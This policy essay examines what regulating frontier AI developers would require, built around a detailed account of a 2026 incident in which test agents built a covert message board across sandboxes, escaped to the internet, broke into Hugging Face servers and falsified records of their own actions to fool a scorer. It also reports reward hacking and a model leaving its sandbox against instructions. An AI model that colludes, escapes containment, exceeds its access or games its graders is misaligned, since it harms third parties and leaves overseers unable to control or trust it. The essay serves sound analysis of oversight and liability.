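# What rigorous regulation of frontier AI would require of developers: understanding, predicting and controlling their systems

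## How frontier AI models are made and why their behaviour is hard to foresee

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models write prose and computer code, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. A model's developer is the company that trains it, not the businesses that build products on it or the people who use it. Laws that single out frontier models usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Frontier AI regulation concerns what developers owe the public before and while they build, use and sell these systems.

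Developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, or predict how they will behave in new situations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026): "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." A law that obliged developers to understand, predict and control their systems would require knowledge that the normal way of making them does not produce.

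### From text to agent

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe of arithmetic that uses them to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. The parameters start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. A program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text and has the model predict the next word (strictly a token, which may be a fragment of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually follows: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for a quarter and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then uses calculus to work out which way a tiny change in each parameter would shrink the penalty, and adjusts all the parameters at once. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned grammar, facts, some arithmetic and several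 programming languages, all stored in the parameters in ways that nobody chose.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. It learns to follow them in post-training, the stage in which, according to OpenAI, much of a model's behaviour takes shape. Developers usually start with worked examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and an update makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Training therefore pushes up the expected score, which is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all attempts, where π(a) is the probability that the model makes attempt a and R(a) is the score.

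Training takes no account of how the model earned its score unless the grader checks the method. If honest work and a shortcut score the same, training strengthens both. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. About a decade ago, a game-playing agent at OpenAI learned to circle a boat-race course, repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more recent case. An agent asked to recreate a software package found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed, then wrote "We just need solve. Fine." and moved on.

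The last step is to connect the model to tools. A surrounding program, called the harness, repeatedly runs the commands that the model writes and feeds the results back to it as new text. A model running in this loop is called an agent. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that is supposed to keep their actions from affecting anything else. Tools make a model's mistakes more serious, because an error in its text can delete a file or send a message.

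### Why there is no drawing to check

By comparison, a bridge engineer can calculate how far a beam will sag before anyone orders steel. For a simple beam supported at both ends with a load P in the middle, the sag is PL³/48EI, where L is the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. Doubling the span therefore increases the sag eightfold. Engine designers similarly use fuel and compression to calculate pressure and heat, and then check whether the metal can withstand them. Engineers still make mistakes. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had not considered how the wind and the deck would act on each other. But engineers could find that cause, put it into equations and check later designs for it.

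AI developers write the training code, choose the data, build the graders, and draft documents about how the model ought to behave. These describe the training process and the intended behaviour, but the actual behaviour depends on the model's parameters, which no person wrote. Anyone who has the parameters can calculate the model's response to a given input, apart from some randomness, by running the model. But developers have no equivalent of the formula engineers use for beams, a short calculation that covers a whole class of untried situations. For an agent, nearly all situations are untried, because what it encounters at the four-hundredth step of a task depends on what it did in the earlier steps.

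Training a model to do one thing can also lead it to do others that its developers did not intend. OpenAI trains some of its agents to delegate work to one another through a dedicated tool. While investigating the events described below, it found rare cases in training where agents without that tool had found side channels and used them to collaborate. The company believes this behaviour generalised from the collaboration it had trained agents to do. A reviewer could not have foreseen it by reading the design documents.

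### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do when it has the choice. A model that can turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in has that capability even if it never uses it. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, catalogued reward hacking, a form of cheating, in its own tests. It judged that the models knew users did not want them to cheat and did so anyway. Making such a model smarter would not obviously stop it from cheating.

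An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capability (what it can do) or its propensity (what it tends to do). ExploitGym, for example, measures capability with 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Propensity is harder to measure because it varies with the setting. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the computer systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. A propensity figure therefore describes a model in a particular setting and gives rather little information about how the same model behaves elsewhere.

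Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, and observed failures that its existing tests had not captured. In one exercise the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat. But entrants to the public benchmark it was working on are supposed to post to a public website, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited use. It published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day its security staff linked a far larger escape to the company's own agents.

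### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online repository where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. It said that its AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion, that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and that it did not know whose model was responsible.

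The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had run the test without the filters that stop its public models from pursuing high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The sandboxes had no direct internet access, and each agent was supposed to work alone.

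The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was accidentally impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and attempted unsuccessfully to break through an internal service that let agents install software. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, used the same service to leave a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents were using it to reach the internet.

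Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that an internal OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the agents. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response had not yet understood that the board existed or why it mattered.

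Agents had a new board running the next day. By 9 July they were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials that other people had carelessly exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators found that the agents had accessed customer data in only five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

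OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and OpenAI went public the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring had been inadequate because it had not known about the break-in for about a week.

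### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Some agents declined and wrote that the activity was unethical. But joining was close to the normal outcome for an agent that had found the board, so a few stray malfunctions are unlikely to explain the attack.

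The investigators found that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. From the published ExploitGym paper, they had inferred that the scorer would check whether they had got the flag by the intended route, and many of them had tasks for which no such route existed. In at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, apparently as small trials. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked which route they had used, and OpenAI noted that the whole effort gained them nothing on the test.

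This evidence is unusually good for an event inside a private company, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The dates and questions were agreed with OpenAI, which could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and said that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted without notice. There was so much text that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that is OpenAI's. OpenAI reports that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that fed into the research model, and that training then reinforced them. It says this "may have contributed" to the behaviour.

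### What should the developer have known?

OpenAI's technical report called the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their assignments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026. His complaint, quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, knowing they were dangerous. No court has yet ruled on that claim. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, according to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The reply has some merit, since Axios reports that Anthropic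 and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

OpenAI could have foreseen the general kind of incident, even though nobody could have derived from the research model's parameters that it would end up inside Hugging Face in the second week of July. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Staff had seen the board and the escapes to the internet weeks beforehand. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

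Regulation could have required OpenAI to examine its own records before it restarted the tests on 7 July. It could have learned from its results which tasks were probably impossible, and from its training records that agents were earning rewards for overstepping their limits, though it measured those rewards only afterwards, with hindsight. Regulation could also have required it to show somebody that the sandbox would contain a model with the skills the test was designed to bring out. A duty to prevent harm that began only at release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model was still in testing and OpenAI never meant to release it.

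## What it means to understand, predict and control a system

Before it restarted its tests on 7 July, OpenAI could have tried to understand why its agents were leaving their sandboxes, to predict how likely they were to do it again, or to control them by building a sandbox they could not leave. A company can do any one of these without the others. A law would have to treat understanding, prediction and control as separate requirements, because each needs different evidence, although people who call for all three tend to treat them as one.

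Understanding a system means being able to explain its behaviour well enough to answer "what if" questions correctly. Someone who understands a beam can say what will happen if the span doubles, without building the longer beam. An explanation that fits only past behaviour does not count as understanding, however convincing it sounds.

Predicting a system means stating in advance, with calibrated confidence, the range of its behaviour under specified conditions, though not necessarily its exact output. Confidence is calibrated if events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A developer who claims that an agent with certain tools and instructions will try to leave its sandbox in one to three runs out of 10,000 has made a prediction that further runs could prove wrong. The claim "Our model is generally safe" includes no conditions or range of behaviour, so no result could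 refute it.

Controlling a system means keeping its behavior within set limits and being able to correct or stop it. The ability to stop a system is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI did not know this for about a week in July.

### How the three come apart

Doctors could predict what aspirin would do long before they understood it. Bayer began selling the drug in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't work out how it relieves pain and fever until 1971. Predictions based on past cases work for similar patients and doses, but they can miss rare harms. Doctors had given aspirin to feverish children for decades when, around 1980, they established its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness.

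Meteorologists, by contrast, understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but their day-by-day forecasts are of little use beyond about two weeks because small errors in measuring today's weather keep growing. If an error doubles every two days, it is 128 times larger after a fortnight, and halving the original error extends the useful forecast by only two days. Meteorologists can still say with great confidence that July in London will be warmer than January. For an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps, predicting the range of its behaviour rather than its exact path is probably the most anyone can hope for.

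Forecasters can predict days ahead roughly where a hurricane will land, but nobody can divert it. From 1962 to 1983 the United States government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds with silver iodide, then gave up. People instead evacuate the coast and build stronger houses.

A farmer can control a bull without understanding how its brain works or predicting where in the field it will be at noon. But he does need to know how hard a bull can push in order to choose a fence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out a research programme on forecasting where AI systems will succeed and fail, cites with approval the view that effective human control of AI requires predictability. The example of the bull suggests that this is true mainly of capability. Good containment depends on an upper bound on what the system could achieve if it tried, rather than a forecast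 of what it will attempt. OpenAI's sandboxes failed because its agents found flaws that nobody knew about.

### Which of them a regulator needs

Whether prediction is enough depends on the harm. It usually is when mistakes are common, small and reversible, such as wrong answers about tax or spreadsheet errors. If the developer publishes honest error rates for stated conditions, customers can decide whether to rely on the product, and its record soon shows whether the rates were right.

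For harms that are severe or irreversible, the regulator needs control. It would be unacceptable to wait for such events to learn how often they occur, so the limits have to hold whatever the system attempts.

Understanding matters most when conditions differ from those already observed, as with a new model, new tools, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, aims to provide this understanding but so far does so only in part. A regulator who insisted on full understanding today would in effect ban frontier models, and people who want a ban should argue for it openly. Medicines regulators approve drugs whose mechanism is unknown, based on trial results. The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a drug, can look for ways around its tests.

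### Predicting what a system can do

Developers can forecast a model's pretraining loss, the average penalty for its wrong guesses, very well. The loss L falls smoothly as they use more computation C for training, roughly as L = kC^(−α), where k and α are constants that they estimate from small models. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

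But loss is an average over all kinds of text, while the public cares about particular abilities, which can improve suddenly even as loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model passes a test of ten additions only if every answer is right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each sum right 80% of the time, it passes 11% of the time. At 95% per sum it passes 60% of the time, and at 99% it passes 90% of the time. Steady improvement on each sum looks like a sudden leap on the test. Breaking into a computer system also takes many steps in a row, so a developer may see little sign of that ability until shortly before a model has it.

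An average test score also reveals little about how a system will perform in a single case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One fails on winding roads, another fails in fog, and the last two fail in no simple pattern. A passenger with a map can tell whether to trust the first, and a regulator could restrict it to straight roads. Neither precaution is possible with the last two. The paper therefore argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance.

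Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make such forecasts for real models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each running from 0 to 5 and above. A language model then rated 16,108 questions, drawn from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, on every scale. They ran each model they tested on all the questions and defined its ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. This is a modest form of understanding as well as prediction, since it also implies that the system would have succeeded if that demand had been lower.

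For each of 15 models, the researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings alone whether the model would answer correctly. They scored these predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the March 2025 preprint, the average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks not used in training and 0.75 on new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were off by about one, two and four percentage points respectively. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

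I would not dismiss these results, and they beat the alternatives on unfamiliar benchmarks by a wide margin.

A forecast of this quality is useful for choosing which questions to send to a cheap model, but it would be weak evidence that an agent cannot do something dangerous. The predictors also lost the most accuracy on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. On new benchmarks, their AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to gaps in their data, including a shortage of questions too hard for the best models. Their data also included few tests of agents. The forecasts were therefore weakest for the most capable kind of system in the study, and even those systems date from early 2025 or before.

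### Predicting what it will do

Predicting how a system will behave is harder, partly because more of a tendency, such as willingness to take risks, is not always better or worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system picks the third option and an overcautious one picks the first, so only a system somewhere in between picks the second, which is worth the most.

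The standard formula for capability gives the probability of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the probability of success in this formula, so it cannot describe a propensity that causes failure when it is either too weak or too strong. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the result to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

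They tested the idea on four propensities, including risk aversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They instructed models to show each propensity at seven strengths, and for most models the measured value closely followed the instructed strength. They then tested whether knowing a model's propensities helps predict its success on six ordinary benchmarks. On benchmarks new to the predictor, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had already seen, AUROC rose by 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

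That is a small gain, and they were still predicting whether an answer would be correct, not whether an agent would cheat or break out of a sandbox. They leave agents on long tasks to future work. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the method to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. So far they have checked only their test questions and have not estimated any system's propensities. A language model that rated 8,374 of the questions recovered the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and to within one level in 83.2%. The list of propensities has no separate entry for cheating or for evading limits.

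A regulator should therefore treat a developer's forecasts of what a system can do as rough evidence, and its forecasts of how the system will behave as much weaker evidence, at least until somebody shows that such forecasts hold in new settings. Until then, regulation has to rely more on control.

### The responsibility gap

If a developer really cannot foresee what its system will do, it may seem unfair to make it answer for the result. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this thought its best-known form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

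1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
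3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, and nobody can read what it has learned from the connections in its network. Neither manufacturer nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible.

It follows that nobody can justly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face this responsibility gap. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child.

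Matthias holds that responsibility requires both control and knowledge, which the Blog of the APA (2023) describes as the received view in analytic philosophy. The weak point is what the person must have known, and when. Nobody at the factory could have foreseen that this robot would gallop into this child on this afternoon, but whoever decided to sell a machine that changes its own gait to homes with children had both knowledge and a choice. Matthias partly recognizes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer of learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell.

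In English law, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does even if he took every care. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured the people inside. Although the elephant was tame, the circus had to pay because it had chosen to keep an elephant. With a dog or a horse, liability depends partly on whether the keeper knew that the particular animal had dangerous habits.

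*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) applied similar reasoning to things. Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts and failed to seal them, and the water burst through into Fletcher's mine. The judges held Rylands liable even though he had not been careless himself. They reasoned that someone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. Courts have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords decided that the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of damage, though not how the thing would escape.

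Neither rule was written for software, and a court might well refuse to extend them to it. But I think they work as an answer to Matthias in most of the cases that matter.

They distinguish the general kind of harm, which the defendant should have foreseen, from the particular event, which he need not have. A developer can know that an agent trained to attack computer systems may attack the wrong one without knowing which one it will be. Even the more lenient rule for dogs would do little to protect a company whose staff had already seen its agents get out. Matthias's third premise is also weaker for frontier models than for his lifts and robots, because a frontier model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so the developer can study the finished model before anyone relies on it.

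*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a demanding standard, under which liability would depend on whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers expected. This removes the incentive developers would have to avoid looking for possible harms if ignorance excused them from blame.

Part of the responsibility gap remains, because a careful developer may still cause a kind of harm that no method would have revealed. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves condemnation. But somebody can owe compensation without deserving condemnation, as the circus did. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

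### Why the duty falls on the company

Matthias's account of the operating manual also helps settle who should carry the duty. In that account, responsibility passes to the user because the manual specifies what the machine will do. The developer of a frontier model cannot write such a manual, so by that reasoning the developer has never fully handed over control. Users remain answerable for what they deliberately do with a model, but they cannot inspect its training or repair its tendencies. The model owns nothing, so it cannot pay for any damage it causes.

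A statute must also define which companies it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that the law should cover large developers as organisations, instead of particular models or uses. In their sample wording, the duties apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

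They argue against defining the law's scope by the model, starting with the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computation it used while answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Counting the operations is also difficult. A company may have to restart a failed training run, or use one model to generate training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether that computation counts. They think defining the law's scope by dangerous properties would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

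Rules about use, by contrast, reach too many people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late to prevent dangers built into a model during training, which its users can seldom detect.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill does not become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The Hugging Face incident, a year after their paper, fits the comparison well. Much of what went wrong lay in OpenAI's procedures for handling warnings, which a rule about the model's properties would not have covered.

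Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Spending is still only a proxy, because a developer that found a much cheaper way to train could reach the frontier while staying below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan find the same fault in thresholds that count computing operations. They can fairly answer that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the methods those companies use. They also allow for mixed designs, such as a law that covers everything a company does once it has trained one sufficiently large model.

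Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier. If a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss it. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more faith in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still want special rules for the leading developers, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

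## Who has to show that a system is safe, and when

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On that evidence OpenAI's decision was sensible, but nobody else had to approve it. No American law required the company to show that the model was safe enough to release. It could have released the model with its test results, so long as it followed its own safety policy.

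A law that covers the right companies must also settle who has to produce evidence about a system's safety and who loses if its safety remains in doubt. Lawyers call the first the burden of production and the second the burden of persuasion, and together they make up the burden of proof.

Suppose a regulator would tolerate a 1% chance that a model causes a certain disaster, and the best available tests can only place the chance between 0.1% and 5%. These results prove neither that the model is too dangerous nor that it is safe enough, so the model is released if the regulator bears the burden of persuasion and withheld if the developer does. Because forecasts of how frontier models will behave are still weak, the burden of persuasion alone will often decide the outcome.

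### From disclosure to approval

A regulator can impose four kinds of duty on a developer, each stricter than the last. A duty to disclose requires the company to publish or report what it is doing and what it knows about the risks. A duty to assess requires it to investigate those risks by testing the system and recording the results. A duty to demonstrate allows it to proceed only if it holds evidence that the risk is acceptable, and a regulator can penalise it later if the evidence falls short. A duty to obtain approval requires it to submit that evidence and wait until somebody outside the company agrees that the risk is acceptable.

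Four kinds of rule would have applied differently to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, a few days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A duty to disclose would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator that the tests were resuming, and perhaps that agents had reached the internet in May. A duty to assess would have required it to review its training records, but it could then have resumed the tests whatever it found. Under a duty to demonstrate, OpenAI would have broken the law by resuming without good evidence that the sandbox would contain the agents. An approval rule would have barred the tests until an outsider had accepted that evidence.

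When a duty begins matters as much as how strict it is. It can begin before a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. A rule requiring approval only for releases would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, but a weaker duty, only to assess models, would have covered it if that duty began at training.

### How American drug law moved the burden

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against adulterated or falsely labelled drugs, but only once they were on sale, and the government had to prove its case. In 1937 S. E. Massengill, a company in Tennessee, sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, and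 the product killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it contained none.

Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to file an application with evidence that a new drug was safe. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, though the agency could extend the period to 180 days. Manufacturers therefore bore the burden of producing evidence, but a busy or hesitant FDA could let a drug through by not objecting in time.

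This nearly happened with thalidomide. The William S. Merrell company applied in 1960 to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly rejected the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. She kept rejecting it for more than a year, despite pressure from the company, until the drug's German maker withdrew it in November 1961 because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Only a handful of cases were in the United States, and some of those came from "investigational" samples that Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors. The law hardly controlled such samples.

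Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962, a new drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected. The FDA had to approve it, and the manufacturer had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it worked. Congress also tightened the rules for testing drugs on people before approval. The effectiveness requirement grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's years of investigating drug prices and useless medicines. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, but the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass it.

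In a 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses caused by the change. Companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the earlier years that predicted the number of new drugs mainly from the size of the market. It implied that companies would have kept introducing about as many without the amendments, so he attributed the whole fall, about 60%, to the law. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their spending on medicines.

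Other economists doubted that the law explained all of it. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. On those figures, regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, accounted for the rest of the increase.

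Some of the missing drugs were also no loss. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman had anticipated this objection and argued that doctors soon stopped prescribing drugs that did not work, though the FDA's tally suggests they did not stop very quickly.

Nobody can count the disasters that drug approval has prevented or name the patients who died waiting for a drug, but officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one. A regulator who approves another thalidomide will face a public inquiry, while one who delays a good drug for two years will probably hear nothing about it. An agency that approved AI models would have the same reason to be too slow.

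### What present laws and bills require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require developers to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each frontier model, and a safety framework that explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks. California also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Neither law lets the state block a release. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed this ban. Even under that version, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

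The European Union asks for more. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice comes close to requiring developers to show that their models are safe, because companies that sign it agree that, before putting a model on the market, they will send regulators a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but it must justify doing so. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI's research model would mostly have been exempt.

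The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, a requirement that resembles licensing, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The safety duties resemble California's. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, report on each new model by the time of its release, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but both decisions would remain with the developer. The very largest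 companies would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers, but would not need a verifier's consent to proceed.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. This is closer to drug law before 1938 than to the rules of 1962.

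The FRONTIER Act would probably have done little to keep OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The evidence OpenAI had in early July, of agents that kept finding ways onto the internet, falls well short of that. The bill also requires a developer to file a report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has lost control of a model, and such a report might have brought in somebody from outside in late May. But the bill does not define loss of control, and the OpenAI leaders responsible for detection had not yet understood what the agents were doing, so they would not have known to report it.

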